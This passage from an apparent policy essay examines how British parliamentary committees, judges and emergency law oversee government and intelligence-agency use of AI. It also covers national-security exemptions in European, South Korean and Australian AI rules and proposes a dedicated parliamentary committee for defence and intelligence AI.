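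The prime minister's power to nominate members does not guarantee that they will obey. In July 2020 Boris Johnson's government wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, to chair the committee. Julian Lewis, another Conservative, won with the votes of the opposition members, and his party expelled him from its parliamentary group that day. A week later the committee published a report on Russia that Johnson had failed to clear for publication before the 2019 election.

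The committee can require information from the agencies, but a minister may withhold sensitive material if national security requires keeping it even from the committee, or any material that could properly be kept from an ordinary Commons committee. In a July 2025 press notice, the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) stressed that classification or sensitivity alone is not enough to justify withholding information, and noted that the agencies provide information on current operations voluntarily. So the committee could examine how an agency had used an AI system last year, but might learn nothing about an operation still under way.

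Before the committee publishes a report, the agencies ask for redactions and must explain what harm each passage would do. If the committee refuses, the head of the agency must argue the case in person. The prime minister then makes the final decision on material that would hamper the agencies' work, and can delay the report by taking a long time to reply. The committee marks every cut with asterisks so readers can see where something is missing.

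The committee's recent complaints are mostly about staff. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, employs the committee's staff and sets their budget, even though the committee oversees parts of that department. In 2013 the committee had 15.1 full-time posts and £1.84 million a year. By 2024 the Cabinet Office had cut this to nine posts and £1.425 million, while annual spending by the organizations the committee oversees had risen by £3 billion in a decade. The annual report says that these problems at times left the committee unable to do its statutory job.

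In May 2025 the chairman, Lord Beamish, accused the government of having "comprehensively dismantled" the safeguards for the committee's independence, according to The Record's *British intelligence facing 'oversight crisis' from government interference*. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that his department had agreed to the increase in money and staff the committee wanted, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026). The increase does not settle who controls the staff, and the committee wants a separate office, which would probably require amending the 2013 act that governs it.

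The committee's remit is also out of date. A memorandum with the prime minister lists the organizations it oversees, and no government has revised the list since 2013, though ministers added the National Cyber Force by letter in 2020. Security work has since spread to other departments. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, belongs to the science department and is not on the list. Jarvis said the memorandum was under review, but the prime minister must agree to any change.

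None of the committee's published work deals mainly with AI. Its latest threat assessment discusses AI as a tool for hostile states and criminals, and its website lists inquiries into cloud technology and into a loss of data about Afghans. Cloud services are a sensible place to start because the agencies will probably run much of their AI on them, but that inquiry began in May 2021, and commercial AI has changed greatly while the committee has been taking evidence.

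The inquiry into the Afghan data leak shows how long a British government can withhold information from Parliament. In February 2022 somebody at the Ministry of Defence leaked details of thousands of Afghans who had asked to move to Britain. After the ministry discovered the leak in 2023, a judge banned reporting of both the leak and the court order itself. The order lasted until July 2025, and in the meantime the government brought people to Britain under a secret program that most members of Parliament knew nothing about. Civil Service World's *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* (2026) reports that the Commons Defence Committee later blamed "prolonged secrecy" and "weak accountability", among other failings. The ministry had a strong reason for secrecy at first, since the Taliban could have used the list to find people, but the secrecy also kept legislators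 from asking whether that reason still held.

### Governing with a majority

In 2024 Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons with about 34 percent of the vote. Under South Korea's rule, ending an emergency in Britain would take 326 votes. The other parties had 239 seats, so even with full attendance they would need 87 Labour members to vote with them. South Korea's opposition could have ended martial law without any votes from Yoon's party.

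A British government with a majority also controls most of the Commons timetable and usually has a majority on the committees that question it. The opposition therefore normally needs the votes of some government MPs to force an answer, unlike an opposition party that controls a committee in the US Congress.

Those members do sometimes rebel. In February 2026 the Commons ordered ministers to release papers about Peter Mandelson, whom Keir Starmer's government had appointed ambassador to Washington and then dismissed. It used a "humble address", a formal request to the king that governments treat as binding. Labour members refused to let ministers decide what to withhold on security grounds, so the government agreed that the Intelligence and Security Committee would decide instead. The committee approved the first proposed redaction in March (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2026). In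 November Catherine Little, the senior official at the Cabinet Office, wrote that more papers should come out before Christmas, that some might go to the committee first, and that the police were still holding others back.

The Commons could use the same procedure to obtain an AI contract or the instructions ministers had given a model, but only if it knew the system existed and enough government members cared.

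Several other checks partly make up for the weakness of the opposition:

- **The prime minister's own party.** More than 50 ministers and aides resigned within a few days in July 2022, which forced Johnson out. No American party can replace a president so quickly.
- **The House of Lords.** The Commons can eventually pass most bills without the Lords' consent, but not a bill to postpone a general election beyond the five-year limit. A prime minister could try to get around this by appointing enough new members.
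- **The emergency law.** Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses approve them. Soldiers who kept members out of Parliament would therefore cause the regulations to expire.
- **Judges.** A judge must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants as well as a minister. People who suspect surveillance can complain to a special tribunal without proving it, which would have helped the plaintiffs who lacked standing in *Clapper*.

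The emergency law is better than the South Korean constitution in one respect, because it requires the government to assemble a majority. But a prime minister with 411 loyal members could easily do so. The judges also depend on honest evidence. In July 2026 a watchdog found that MI5 had misled courts about a neo-Nazi informant, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026), and the government promised tighter oversight.

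Morgan McSweeney, Starmer's former chief of staff, argued for fewer rules on the prime minister when he gave evidence in November 2026 to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's inquiry, *The UK's constitutional safeguards* (2026). He said governments lose legitimacy by failing to deliver what they promised as well as by abusing power, and he would keep the rules that prevent abuse. Those rules are hard to identify, because a rule that only slows a well-meaning government may later stop one that tries to abuse its power.

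### AI laws that leave out national security

European AI rules do little to fill these gaps. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and regulates many police systems, but it does not apply to AI that governments use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. An intelligence service could use facial recognition software for national security without following the act, but police who used the same software to investigate crimes would have to follow it, even if they borrowed it from the intelligence service.

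The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and Britain signed it that day. The convention requires governments to protect democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and judicial independence, from AI that could undermine them. This comes close to a rule against entrenchment, but countries need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defense. National security work must still respect human rights law and democratic processes, so the exclusion does not make abuse legal, but it removes duties, such as documenting systems and assessing their risks, that would help outsiders discover abuse.

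Governments have a fair argument for treating intelligence differently, since publishing details of a spy agency's AI would help the people it watches. That argument supports keeping oversight secret and leaving it to cleared legislators and judges, but it doesn't justify having no specific rules.

On December 26, 2024, soon after soldiers had broken into its building, South Korea's National Assembly passed a general AI law that exempts systems used only for national defense or national security. A presidential decree sets the details of the exemption, so the executive helps decide which of its own systems the law covers. Australia's policy on AI in government also exempts the defense portfolio and the intelligence agencies.

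Recent parliamentary proposals focus on ordinary departments. In March 2025 the Commons Public Accounts Committee complained that British departments had published only 33 records of the algorithms they used, and it called for more transparency. In May 2026 the science department promised in a letter to carry out the committee's recommendations in full but defended delays to some of them, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). In Australia, Parliament's public accounts committee recommended in early 2025 that a permanent joint committee oversee the government's use of AI. Unlike O'Keefe's proposal for the United States, neither the British nor the Australian proposal would require legislators to approve a system before ministers deployed it.

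Britain's planned committee on nuclear weapons may be a better model for overseeing military AI. In June 2026 the government agreed to seek a Commons committee to examine spending and programs in the Defence Nuclear Enterprise (2026), the organizations that build and maintain Britain's nuclear deterrent. Ministers have thus accepted that a very secret program can have its own parliamentary overseers. Parliament could ask for a similar committee on AI in defense and intelligence, with an opposition chair, its own technical staff and a budget that the Cabinet Office cannot cut.
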